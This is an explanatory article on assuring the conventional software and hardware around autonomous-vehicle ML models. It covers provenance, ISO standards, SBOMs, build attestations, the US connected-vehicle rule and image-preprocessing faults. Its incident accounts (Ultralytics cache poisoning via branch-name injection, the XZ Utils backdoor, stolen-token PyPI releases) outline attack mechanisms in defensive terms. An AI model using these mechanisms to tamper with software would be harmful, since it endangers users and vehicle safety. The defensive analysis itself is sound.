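# Assuring the non-ML components of autonomous vehicles when their origin is uncertain

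## What the supporting components are and why their origin matters

An autonomous vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver, using sensors to observe the road and computers to decide what to do. Machine learning (ML) does part of this work. Developers train a model on many example images, and it can then recognize a pedestrian or a stop sign in new ones. The rest of the vehicle is conventional software and hardware, including cameras, the programs that operate them, image libraries, operating systems and processors. Developers also rely on compilers and training programs long before the vehicle reaches a road.

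A *supporting component* is any software or hardware part of the driving system, or of its development tools, that is not itself a trained model. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) uses a narrower term, "programmed component", for software written in a programming language, as opposed to a trained "ML component". "Supporting component" also covers hardware and tools. Vehicle makers write some supporting components themselves. Many others come from open-source projects or are commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products, which a supplier sells to many customers and often delivers without source code. The maker may then be unable to show who built the part, how, or to what standard. This matters because supporting components prepare all of a model's inputs and carry out all of its calculations.

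### An example vehicle

A simple example is a vehicle whose only task is to brake for people, cars and stop signs ahead. Its front camera produces a stream of frames, and a device driver (the program through which the operating system controls a device) copies each frame into memory. A high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million numbers. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that images of that size are awkward for machine learning, so developers usually scale them down or cut them up first. In this example, an open-source library scales them down.

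A neural network then detects objects in the smaller image and outputs a box around each one with a label such as "pedestrian". A tracker matches boxes from one frame to the next and estimates each object's position and speed. A braking planner compares those estimates with the vehicle's own speed and path and decides whether to brake. The network runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once, and an operating system allocates memory and processor time. The maker bought the GPU and the operating system.

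| Part | Trained? | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | No | COTS hardware, with the supplier's own software inside |
| Camera driver | No | COTS, often without source code |
| Image-resizing library | No | Open source |
| Detector: the learned weights | Yes | The maker's own training, often starting from published weights |
| Detector: the program that loads and runs the weights | No | Open source, or from the GPU supplier |
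| Tracker | No | In-house, often on top of open-source mathematics libraries |
| Braking planner | No | In-house |
| GPU and its libraries | No | COTS |
| Operating system | No | COTS or open source |
| Compiler and training code | No | Open source or COTS |

The detector takes up two rows because it has two parts, which people tend to speak of together as "the model". Training produces the weights, a file of numbers. The code that reads the file, multiplies the weights by pixel values and outputs bounding boxes is conventional software, and it can contain conventional bugs.

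In a real system such as Apollo, made by the Chinese company Baidu, ordinary code surrounds many trained models. *Moving Forward* (2024), an account of Apollo's ninth release, lists a camera detector based on YOLO ("You Only Look Once", a common open-source object detector), another network for the laser range sensor, and a Kalman filter, a conventional algorithm for combining noisy measurements, that can merge the two networks' outputs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that Peng and colleagues counted 28 neural networks in Apollo. Some of them take other networks' outputs as input, while ordinary code discards invalid results and patches imperfect ones. A fault in that code could therefore corrupt both one network's output and another's input.

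Some vehicles have no separate tracker or planner. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) compares the example's modular design, which is widespread in industry, with end-to-end designs, in which one trained model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. Modules make it easier to find the source of a malfunction, though a small error in one can cascade into the next. If the example vehicle were end-to-end, the model would replace its tracker and planner. The vehicle would still have the camera, driver, resizing library, GPU and operating system, but less conventional code after the model to catch a bad output.

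### Assurance, faults and integrity levels

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system has some property, in this case safety. It usually produces an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The TIGARS project report, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), builds these cases from claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that link the evidence to the claims. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption.

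Supporting components are easily treated as assumptions. Paterson and colleagues set out a six-stage assurance method for trained models and illustrate it on a chain almost identical to the example vehicle's, running from camera through pre-processing and detector to brakes. Hardware and supporting libraries first appear in the sixth stage, in a log of deployment assumptions. Engineers check that the vehicle's platform matches the log and retest the model on that platform. The method does not cover the broader safety assessment of the surrounding system, which is reasonable as long as someone does that assessment separately.

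Engineers treat random and systematic faults differently. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Engineers can estimate how often such failures happen and protect against them with a duplicate part. A *systematic fault* is a flaw in the design or code that causes a failure whenever the same conditions occur. Software does not wear out, so its own faults are all systematic. If the resizing library mishandles frames of a certain width, it does so in every vehicle that carries that version, and a second copy of the library makes the same mistake.

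Paterson and colleagues derive an example requirement that a detector find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on the vehicle's path. The decision component has many frames to work with, so scattered misses need not matter much. But a systematic fault upstream could make the detector miss the same sign in frame after frame as the vehicle approaches. An average error rate measured over a test set would not reveal that pattern.

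ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires more rigour at higher *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs), which run from A to D. Salay and colleagues explain that engineers first assign a level to the safety goal that addresses a hazard, and the requirements they derive from that goal inherit it. In the edition that Salay and colleagues analysed, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (carrying on with reduced function after an error) from ASIL C upwards, and independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D. An element labelled QM, for quality management, does not require safety management under the standard.

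In the example vehicle, "brake for a pedestrian ahead" would carry a demanding safety level, and the planner, tracker and detector would inherit requirements from it. The volunteers who wrote the resizing library did not know about any such requirements.

### Provenance and pre-existing software

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), a supplement to ISO 26262 usually cited as ISO/PAS 8926, deals with software of this kind. It defines a *pre-existing software architectural element* (here shortened to "pre-existing software element") as available software, off-the-shelf or custom, that was neither built to order nor developed to conform with ISO 26262. The resizing library meets both conditions. ISO gives an operating system and a device driver as examples of elements that can be safety-related, and the example vehicle has both.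 The definition covers only software, so it excludes the GPU chip.

Such an element counts as safety-related if engineers have allocated a safety requirement to it, or if its errors can lead to a violation of one. The second condition covers the resizing library even if no project document mentions it.

The same text defines *provenance* as "information regarding the origins, custody and ownership of a software and its associated data". An earlier draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), has the same two definitions in substance and credits this one to the SAA Glossary of 2005, a dictionary of archivists' terms. The ISO committee replaced the glossary's "item or collection" with software and its data. The word covers the same kind of information here as it does in archives, where someone who has established a letter's provenance knows who wrote it and who has kept it since, but may not know whether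 it is truthful.

### Where a component came from, and whether it works

People often merge the questions of where a component came from and whether it works correctly, but evidence for one does little to answer the other. If the maker downloads the resizing library from the project's official site, verifies the digital signature and can name every contributor, the library's origin is very clear. The library may still round pixel coordinates the wrong way and shift every object slightly to the left.

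Suppose the camera driver arrived years ago as a compiled file from a supplier that has since closed, and has delivered ten million test frames without an error. The vehicle maker has learned a good deal about how the driver behaves under the test conditions, but little about how it behaves in other conditions and nothing about who wrote it or which source code it came from.

Origin still matters indirectly. ISO reasons that uncertainty about how software was developed may raise the likelihood of systematic faults in it. Testing covers only some of the conditions that could trigger such a fault, so assessors also want to know how carefully the developers worked, which is hard to find out without knowing who they were. ISO suggests that assessors consult material including the element's requirements, design specification, configuration data and any earlier verification report, and it marks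 each of these as coming "from an external source". Assessors of the defunct supplier's driver cannot ask the supplier for this material.

Provenance also links evidence to the component installed in the vehicle. ISO applies its assessment to one specific version and configuration. Thorough test results for one version of the resizing library are useful only if the vehicle contains that version, built with the tested settings, and the tests alone cannot show that it does.

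The field uses "provenance" loosely, and so does ISO. When ISO grades provenance to classify an element, it looks for evidence of the development process, not of custody or ownership. A component's owner can be fully documented even when its development process is not. When someone describes a component's provenance as "uncertain", it helps to ask which of the three they don't know.

### How the TIGARS project stated the problem

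Safety engineers were worried about software of uncertain origin before they had to consider neural networks. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome's *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)* summarised a study by the consultancy Adelard for the UK Health and Safety Executive on how to justify using such software in safety-related applications. Adelard later led TIGARS with City, University of London, two Japanese universities and the Witz Corporation, and Robin Bloomfield worked on both projects. The new element in TIGARS was a trained model that depends on such software.

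In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) write that the supporting parts of an autonomous system are hard to assure because commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) and open-source components lead to "uncertain provenance". They add that errors in those parts "can propagate and affect the functionality of the ML model". They then try static analysis, which examines code without running it, on YOLO. Static analysis can find a defect in a library, but it doesn't establish who wrote the library.

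In the 2020 report, Bloomfield and colleagues hold that an assurance case needs a separate claim about trust in the supply chain, in addition to claims about how components behave, but they put the supply chain outside the project's scope. TIGARS therefore covers faults and their effects much more than provenance, though the word "provenance" comes up often.

The report's central point about faults is that common defects in supporting software can have unfamiliar consequences. For example, a loop might read one element past the end of an array. In conventional code, a reviewer can usually tell what the array is for. If it holds distances to tracked objects, the planner may get a nonsense distance, and the reviewer can work out what the brakes would do. In the code that runs a neural network, the stray value enters a long series of multiplications and additions. It may change nothing, or it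 may change the label on an object, depending on how sensitive the network is to that value. Overflow and underflow, which occur when a result is too large or too small for the computer to store properly, could leave some of the network's connections multiplying by zero. Bloomfield and colleagues think the effect on classification is hard to predict except very broadly.

This reasoning is sound within limits. Nobody wrote down what each weight is for, so a reviewer has no design intent to check a corrupted value against. Salay and colleagues, however, find less that is new. In their analysis, a fault in an ML component can only raise its error rate, and since most software failures also take the form of a wrong output for some input, the existing failure analysis in ISO 26262 applies. They add that some faults that seem specific to neural networks, such as a neuron whose connections change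 at random during operation, are really conventional faults in the underlying software.

These positions are compatible because they concern different tasks. An engineer does not need to trace an array overrun through the network when designing the planner on the assumption that the detector may output anything at any moment. But arguing that a particular known defect in the resizing library is harmless does require such tracing, and this is where the difficulty described in the TIGARS report arises.

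The evidence behind the TIGARS statement was thin when the team made it. The 2019 article supports the sentence about propagation with a single citation, to robustness tests of autonomy software. The 2020 report describes what those tests found: a robotics system in which a "Not a Number" value, the marker a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result, could cause uncontrolled acceleration. As described, the coding error affects the motor without passing through a trained model. The array and overflow cases are thought experiments. Even so, the report's recommendations introduce the point with the words "It has been demonstrated".

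The TIGARS statement contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that faults in supporting components change the output of trained models. A single well-documented case would establish that this can happen, but not how often it does or whether it would make the vehicle behave dangerously. The second is that these effects are harder to predict than the effects of the same faults on ordinary code. Testing this would require putting similar faults into both kinds of software and comparing how well engineers predict the results.

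## Establishing what is in the vehicle and where it came from

To examine either claim in a real vehicle, an engineer has to know which components the vehicle contains. The example vehicle has ten functional parts, but these would probably contain hundreds of software packages, because most of the parts include code from other projects, which in turn include code from others.

*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) divides the supply chain into six layers: open-source libraries, bought modules such as mapping services, the maker's own code, the pipelines that build and test software, the channels that deliver updates, and the cloud services that support vehicles on the road. A list of the files in the vehicle covers only about half of these layers.

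### Taking the inventory

The easiest packages to list are direct dependencies, which the vehicle maker's developers chose. For example, an image-resizing library they chose would appear in the list that the package manager (the tool that downloads libraries) reads before each build. Indirect dependencies are the packages that those packages need. The resizing library might call a second library to decode JPEG files, and the second might call a third to decompress data. Nobody at the vehicle maker chose the third library, but the package manager can usually list it.

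Developers sometimes paste another project's source files into their own, and the package manager can't list these vendored copies. If the resizing library contains a five-year-old copy of a JPEG decoder, the maker can update the official decoder everywhere else in the vehicle and still ship the old one. Some tools find vendored copies by comparing source files with large collections of known ones, but this works less well once somebody has edited the copy.

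The camera driver came as a compiled file, so there is no source to compare. The maker can ask the supplier for a list of contents, or scan the file for leftover text, function names and characteristic patterns of instructions. A scan gives probable matches, and it can miss a library if the supplier stripped out the names.

The camera also contains firmware, which sets exposure and corrects colour before the driver receives a frame. A supplier may change firmware between production batches without changing the part number, and two apparently identical cameras will then process the same scene differently. The engineer therefore needs the firmware version read from each device.

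The detector's published starting weights also need an entry giving their publisher, version and training data, where known. A weights file should contain only numbers, but one saved in Python's pickle format, which many developers have used for weights, can also contain code that runs when a program loads the file. Newer formats such as safetensors do not allow this.

Build tools are the easiest part to forget because they aren't installed in the vehicle. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) examines one of them, cibuildwheel, which compiles Python packages for release and is used by about 2,700 publishing workflows. It downloads interpreters and other tools from seven outside hosts without checking them against a fixed *hash* (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the file does). A developer who reads only the project's workflow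 file won't see these downloads.

Nesbitt also tried to copy every GitHub repository linked from a package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry of Python software. About 20% of the links failed because the repository had disappeared, become private or changed its name. The packages still install normally, so a maker could be using an open-source component whose source code it can no longer find.

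### What an SBOM entry contains

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out seven minimum fields for each entry. The table shows these fields for the example vehicle's image library, plus a hash, which many SBOMs add. The names and values are invented.

| Field | Entry for the image library |
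|---|---|
| Supplier | libresize project (volunteers) |
| Component name | libresize |
| Version | 2.4.1 |
| Unique identifier | pkg:github/libresize/libresize@2.4.1 |
| Dependency relationship | Part of camera-preprocessing 5.2; needs jpegdecode 3.0 |
| Author of the SBOM data | Vehicle maker's build team |
| Timestamp | 3 November 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 9f2c…e41a |

If someone discovers a defect in libresize 2.4.1, the vehicle maker can search its SBOMs and find the affected vehicles in minutes. This is the main use of an SBOM, and it depends on the SBOM being complete. An SBOM made from the package manager's records omits vendored copies, and one made by scanning finished files omits the compiler and the training code.

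Even a complete entry omits a lot. If the maker compiled libresize with an option that lets the compiler reorder arithmetic for speed, some pixel values may differ slightly from those the tested build produces. Of the fields that describe the library itself, only the hash would change, and nobody can tell from a hash what changed or why. The entry also has no field for how carefully the volunteers worked, which is the information most needed for ISO's assessment of pre-existing software. The two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added fields for models and datasets, and a safety profile for SPDX is meant to link components to safety requirements.

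### Contracts and readable code

For a COTS component, the maker has a contract that can require the supplier to provide an SBOM, announce changes in advance, keep old versions available and allow audits. If the camera driver fails, the maker can call the supplier and perhaps sue it. But standard software licences usually cap the supplier's liability far below the cost of a crash or a recall, and the maker can't read the code to find out what went wrong. The contract is also worth little if the supplier closes, as the example driver's supplier did.

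The position is roughly reversed for the resizing library. Anyone can read the code, correct it and keep using it after the volunteers lose interest. Common open-source licences offer the code "as is" and disclaim all warranties, so the vehicle maker effectively becomes its own supplier. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A manufacturer who builds such software into a product can still be liable for the product.

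Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) and open-source software overlap. COTS products often contain open-source libraries, and some companies sell tested versions of open-source systems with a support contract. It is therefore useful for an assessor to ask who can inspect the code, whether anyone has done so, and who has agreed to take responsibility for it.

### Signatures, attestations and reproducible builds

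Several techniques can check an inventory's claims about files. The oldest is the digital signature. The developer computes the file's hash and encrypts it with a private key, and the recipient uses the matching public key to check that the hash belongs to the file received. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the file since someone with the private key signed it, but that person may have been careless or malicious, or may have stolen the key.

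A *build attestation* adds a record of how the file was built. The service that compiles the software writes and signs this record, which links the file's hash to a source repository, a particular version of the code and the workflow that ran. in-toto is a widely used framework for such records. In its original form, the project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and who may perform it, and whoever performs a step signs a list of its input and output files. A verifier can then check that no step is missing and that the output of "compile" is the same file that entered "package".

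SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a build record can be trusted. At build level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write a false one on a laptop. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from each other and to keep the signing key away from the commands the project supplies.

An attestation proves where a service built the file and what it used, if the service is honest. Nesbitt stresses that signing is the last step, so an attacker who compromises any earlier step still gets a genuine signature. This limit matters in nearly every recent attack.

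Reproducible builds remove some of the need to trust the service. Developers hold constant everything that normally makes two builds differ, such as timestamps, file order and compiler version, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If several independent parties rebuild libresize and all get the hash in the SBOM, the file almost certainly matches its source. To defeat this check, an attacker would have to corrupt all of their build environments in the same way, for example through a compiler that they all downloaded. A match doesn't show that the source itself is safe, since it may contain a bug or a backdoor.

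Only someone with the supplier's source code can rebuild the camera driver, which is a reason to ask for an independent rebuild in the contract. The method also rarely works for trained weights, because GPUs often add numbers in a varying order. This changes the rounding, so a second training run produces a slightly different file.

### The Ultralytics compromise, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python package for training and running YOLO, the family of object detectors on which Apollo's camera detector is based. According to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, a GitHub user named openimbot opened two odd draft pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) on 4 December 2024. According to Nesbitt, the attacker had written commands into the name of the proposed code branch, and an automated workflow inserted that name into a command line.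 The commands planted files in a cache that the build service keeps to save time. Ultralytics had fixed the same flaw that August but reintroduced it ten days after publishing a warning about it.

The real publishing workflow then loaded the cache and built versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with a cryptocurrency miner inside. Later the attacker uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, using an old access token that nobody had revoked. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious packages were available for more than 12 hours. One of the malicious versions was meant to fix the problem, as Wiz notes, so users who updated promptly could have installed the miner while trying to avoid it.

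PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) confirms that Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 came through the project's normal workflow, and their attestations accurately recorded this. (According to Nesbitt's later account, these two versions were also uploaded with a stored token, but PyPI had the logs.) Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, was therefore wrong to say that the attack "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". The security company Socket recounts how William Woodruff, whose firm helped to build that system, disagreed with Jocher and pointed to the valid attestations on the compromised packages. The attestations helped investigators tell that the malware had entered through the source or the build, but they would not have stopped anyone from installing it.

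Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestation, so a tool that required one would have rejected them, but PyPI's analysis described such tools as a future development. Independently rebuilding the earlier pair from the public source, without the poisoned cache, should have revealed the tampering because the result would not have contained the miner. SLSA's level 3 also forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. An SBOM would have correctly recorded "ultralytics 8.3.41", but this would have helped only afterwards, in finding the infected machines.

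The miner used up processor time, and none of these accounts describes any change to a detector's output. The incident shows only that an attacker can get access to a model's supporting software, but an attacker who can run a miner on a training machine can usually also edit images, labels or weights.

### The XZ Utils backdoor, March 2024

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools with a library, liblzma, that many Linux systems contain. It is a good example of an indirect dependency that is easy to overlook. OpenSSH, the program that most Linux machines use for remote login, does not itself use liblzma. But Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to work with the system manager systemd, and a systemd library needs liblzma.

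In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes discovering the backdoor by accident, after noticing that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8 with the new library. Freund, who is not a security researcher, traced the delay to a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of the library. It intercepted a cryptographic function during login, apparently to let someone in without permission.

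The attacker had split the backdoor in two. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing the library. The line that activated it was only in the release archives, the bundles that distributions download and compile. Someone who compiled the repository directly would have got a clean library. The activating script also stopped unless it was running on 64-bit Intel-type Linux, with particular build tools, as part of a Debian or RPM package build. It would have done nothing on the Arm chips that many vehicle computers use, but most of the workstations that build software for those computers don't use Arm chips.

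Checking the signature would not have helped. Replying within the hour on the same mailing list, Liguori (2024) inferred that the attacker held the project's signing key. Freund thought the committer was probably directly involved, given several weeks of activity that included messages promoting "fixes" for the errors the backdoor caused. An attestation from a distribution's build service would have correctly shown that the service compiled the official release archive, but it would not have exposed the backdoor. An independent rebuild from that archive under the same conditions would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

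Comparing the release archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line. This check is easy to run, but release archives often contain generated files that differ for legitimate reasons, and a reviewer has to sort through them. The attacker could also have put the activating line in the repository, where only someone reading the build scripts carefully might have found it.

### Compromises in 2026

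Six of the ten incidents in Nesbitt's list ended with a malicious package on PyPI, and five of those six happened between March and May 2026. The one most relevant to the example vehicle involved "lightning", the package for PyTorch Lightning, a framework for writing training code. In April 2026 an attacker used a leaked long-lived access token to publish a version that stole credentials. Nesbitt found nothing wrong with the project's publishing workflow. The project could have stopped the attack by revoking the old token and using *trusted publishing*, in which PyPI accepts only a short-lived token that the build service creates for each release.

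A missing attestation would not have been a warning here, because attestations on PyPI depend on trusted publishing and the genuine releases presumably had none either. Rebuilding the package from source should have shown that the compromised release didn't match it. Most projects still don't use trusted publishing, as lightning didn't then. Of about 56,000 repositories that use PyPI's standard publishing tool, only about 22% had moved to trusted publishing by May.

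It isn't a complete remedy. In May 2026, attackers poisoned a build cache belonging to the "mistralai" package, much as they had at Ultralytics. The planted code then ran inside the publishing job and copied the short-lived token from the machine's memory. Because the token was genuine, the index accepted the upload. Nesbitt counts 1,348 PyPI projects whose workflow files appear to permit the same attack, though settings that the scan couldn't detect may protect some of them.

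Attacks continued in October, when hackers compromised LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen GitHub tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them, so requiring approval before each release would not have been enough. The malware used Python's startup hooks, so it ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never called LiteLLM (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). In November, attackers took over a Microsoft Python package and released two malicious versions in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

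Neither package belongs in a car, but both could easily be on the computer of an engineer who has the password to the vehicle's build system. That is a good reason to extend the inventory to development machines.

Three weeks before one of the spring incidents, Nesbitt scanned the workflows of the package elementary-data with zizmor, a free tool that looks for unsafe build settings. The scan flagged the exact line that the attacker later exploited. A vehicle maker can run the same scan on an open-source component in seconds. It gives evidence about how the project makes its releases, which signatures and SBOMs don't cover.

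### The US rule on software linked to China or Russia

US law now requires many vehicle makers to investigate one aspect of provenance. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on connected vehicles, meaning road vehicles that communicate by radio with outside networks or devices. The rule took effect on 17 March 2025 (BIS, 2025) and covers vehicles with a weight rating of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). It addresses the national security risk that a foreign government might use a supplier to collect data or take control of vehicles.

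eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) restricts two groups of components from suppliers under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. They are hardware for vehicle connectivity, such as cellular modems, and "covered software" that directly enables connectivity or an automated driving system. An automated driving system must be able to perform the entire driving task, so a robotaxi has one, but the example vehicle, which automates only braking, does not. The hardware ban does not cover cameras, radar or laser sensors, even in a robotaxi.

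The software definition has large exclusions. It excludes firmware, as well as subcomponents that suppliers made before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese- or Russian-controlled organization maintains them afterwards. It also excludes open-source software, unless someone has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result.

Baidu's Apollo illustrates this last exclusion. Baidu is a Chinese company, but as the rule is worded, an American maker could use any Apollo code that Baidu publishes in full. If the maker improved that code and kept the improvement private, the exclusion could stop applying. A maker with a safety fix for such a library would therefore have a legal reason either to publish the fix or not to make it.

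Makers must file a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year. In it they certify that they have investigated their suppliers and hold documents, "either through an SBOM or otherwise", that give at least the component's name, its supplier, an "author name" and a timestamp for every proprietary addition to the covered software. They don't have to file again just because the software has changed. This suits a rule about who controls the supplier, but it would work poorly for a safety assessment, which applies to only one version of the software.

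The software restrictions start with model year 2027, as does a ban on sales by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, which applies regardless of who wrote their software. The hardware restrictions start with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. BIS can authorize exceptions, either generally or case by case for individual applicants. The general authorizations include an Approved Supplier Registry, described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations*. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported in June that Ford had applied to continue importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus. DIGITIMES's *BIS blocks Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (2026), citing Polestar's September filing, reports that the Swedish brand, which is backed by China's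 Geely, applied unsuccessfully.

Congress may soon go further. In early December 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced an agreement in principle on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would put similar restrictions into statute. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that the House version adds Iran and North Korea, keeps the 2027 date for software, and would expire after 15 years unless the Commerce Department extends it. The House may consider the bill in the week of 7 December, and the 2025 rule remains in force until the bill passes.

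The rule's practical value for safety is indirect. It forces makers to ask suppliers for records that many of them had never requested.

### Code that an AI system wrote

The rule's phrase "author name" has become harder to interpret. In an SBOM, the author is whoever compiled the list. In a code repository, the author is usually the person who submitted the change, who may now have written little or none of it. A developer can ask an AI system for a faster resizing routine, skim the result and submit it under their own name. The repository, the build attestation and the SBOM would look the same as if the developer had typed every line.

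Many open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, require each contributor to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor wrote the code or has the right to submit it. Someone who submits AI-generated code may not know what material the model drew on. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024, and other projects ask contributors to disclose them. Both policies depend on contributors' honesty, since nobody can reliably identify AI-written code by reading it.

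It is debatable how much this matters for assurance. A volunteer who wrote a function in 2009 and can no longer be reached can't explain it either, and thorough review and testing are valuable whoever wrote the code. But ISO's classification of pre-existing software uses evidence of the development process. For generated code, that evidence would include which model produced it, what instructions the model was given, and what a human checked afterwards, and few projects keep such records.

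Some makers use two libraries so that one can catch the other's mistakes, assuming that separate teams are unlikely to make the same error. That assumption is weaker if both teams had the same AI system write their pixel-rounding code. Checking the two projects' contributor lists would not reveal this, because the lists would still show different people.

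## Tracing faults that change what the model sees

With an inventory, the maker knows which resizing library is in the vehicle, but not what a fault in that library would do to the detector. To find out, an engineer can follow one camera frame from the lens to the network's input and ask at each step what could go wrong and whether anyone would notice. A black or striped frame is easy to notice, but a faulty frame that still looks like an ordinary street is more dangerous because the rest of the vehicle will process it as usual.

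| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical fault | How the faulty image looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and image processor | Light | A picture, often compressed | New firmware changes exposure or sharpening | Normal |
| Driver | Data from the camera | A frame in memory | The driver delivers the previous frame again | Normal, but old |
| Decoding | Compressed picture | Brightness and colour values | A second library rounds differently | Normal |
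| Colour conversion | Brightness and colour values | Red, green and blue values | Red and blue change places | Obviously wrong, if someone looks |
| Resizing | 1920 × 1080 pixels | 640 × 640 pixels | Stretching, or another way of blending pixels | Slightly distorted |
| Normalisation | Whole numbers from 0 to 255 | Decimals in the range used in training | Wrong range | Washed out, or far too bright |
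| Calibration | Pixel positions and mounting angles | Positions on the road | The camera has turned slightly | Normal, but objects are misplaced |
| Timestamping | A frame and a clock reading | A frame with a capture time | The software records the arrival time instead | Normal, but wrongly dated |
| Message transport | A frame with its timestamp | The same frame in another program | Delay or loss | Normal, but old or missing |

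The order of the processing steps varies between vehicles. For example, timestamping should happen at capture, and a camera-only vehicle uses its calibration mainly after detection, to locate the object.

### Camera, driver and decoder

The camera's firmware controls an image signal processor (ISP), which turns raw sensor readings into a picture, reduces noise and sharpens edges. There is no single correct result, so a supplier can retune the ISP and still meet its specification. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on different models of mobile device. Compression and ISPs were important causes. Automotive cameras may differ from one another less than phones do, but a firmware update could plausibly change classifications in a similar way.

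Camera driver faults can be obvious or invisible. One row of the example vehicle's frame takes up 1920 × 3 = 5,760 bytes, and a driver might pad it to 5,888 so that each row starts at a convenient memory address. A program that doesn't expect the padding reads each row 128 bytes further out of place than the last, so the image slants, and an engineer sees this in the first minute of testing. But if the driver keeps two frames in memory and delivers the wrong one, the detector receives an undistorted image of the street that is slightly out of date.

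Two correct JPEG decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same file, because JPEG libraries approximate the same mathematics in different ways and some give up a little accuracy for speed. This matters if the maker trained the detector with one decoder and installed another in the vehicle.

### Colour conversion and integer arithmetic

Many cameras and decoder chips store brightness separately from colour, and a conversion step turns this into red, green and blue. Some software uses the order blue, green, red instead. If the two orders are mixed up, a stop-sign pixel with red 200, green 30 and blue 40 becomes blue. A person would notice the wrong colour, but the debugging window may not show it. The viewer in OpenCV, a common image library, reads blue first, so it displays a blue-first image correctly even when the network needs red first.

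Arithmetic on pixels can give wrong values because an 8-bit pixel can hold only 0 to 255. If a brightness correction adds 100 to a pixel of 200, the result of 300 doesn't fit, and in many programs it wraps around to 300 − 256 = 44, which turns a bright pixel dark. Subtraction can wrap too, so 20 − 30 gives 246. An average can be wrong even when the correct result would fit. The mean of 200 and 100 is 150, but a program that first stores the sum in 8 bits gets 44 / 2 = 22.

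Whether this happens depends on the library. Adding two 8-bit arrays in NumPy, Python's standard array library, wraps around silently, while OpenCV's addition function stops at 255. A developer who replaces one with the other to tidy the code can introduce the fault even though the formula looks the same. The result may never exceed 255 on an overcast day, but in low sun the fault could put dark patches on a pedestrian's white coat.

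### Resizing

The example vehicle's detector takes an image of 640 × 640 pixels. Squeezing a 1920 × 1080 frame to fit divides widths by 3 but heights by only about 1.7. A pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 180 tall becomes 20 by 107, which is unnaturally thin. *Letterboxing* avoids this by dividing both dimensions by 3 and filling the remaining space with plain bars, so the pedestrian becomes 20 by 60. Either method works if the developers also used it in training.

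The library must also calculate where each new pixel lies. When it shrinks an image by a factor of 3, the centre of the first output pixel should fall on the middle one of the first three input pixels. Code that multiplies positions by 3 reads the first one instead and shifts everything by one input pixel. For a camera that covers 60 degrees with 1920 pixels, this shift misplaces an object 60 metres away by about 3 centimetres, which is harmless for braking.

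How the library blends neighbouring pixels often matters more. "Bilinear" resizing averages nearby pixels according to their distance, but libraries differ in how many they include when shrinking an image. Using too few causes aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false patterns. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, requests the same bilinear resize from several libraries. Its test code had to switch off anti-aliasing explicitly in two of them, and cropping and rounding could still differ.

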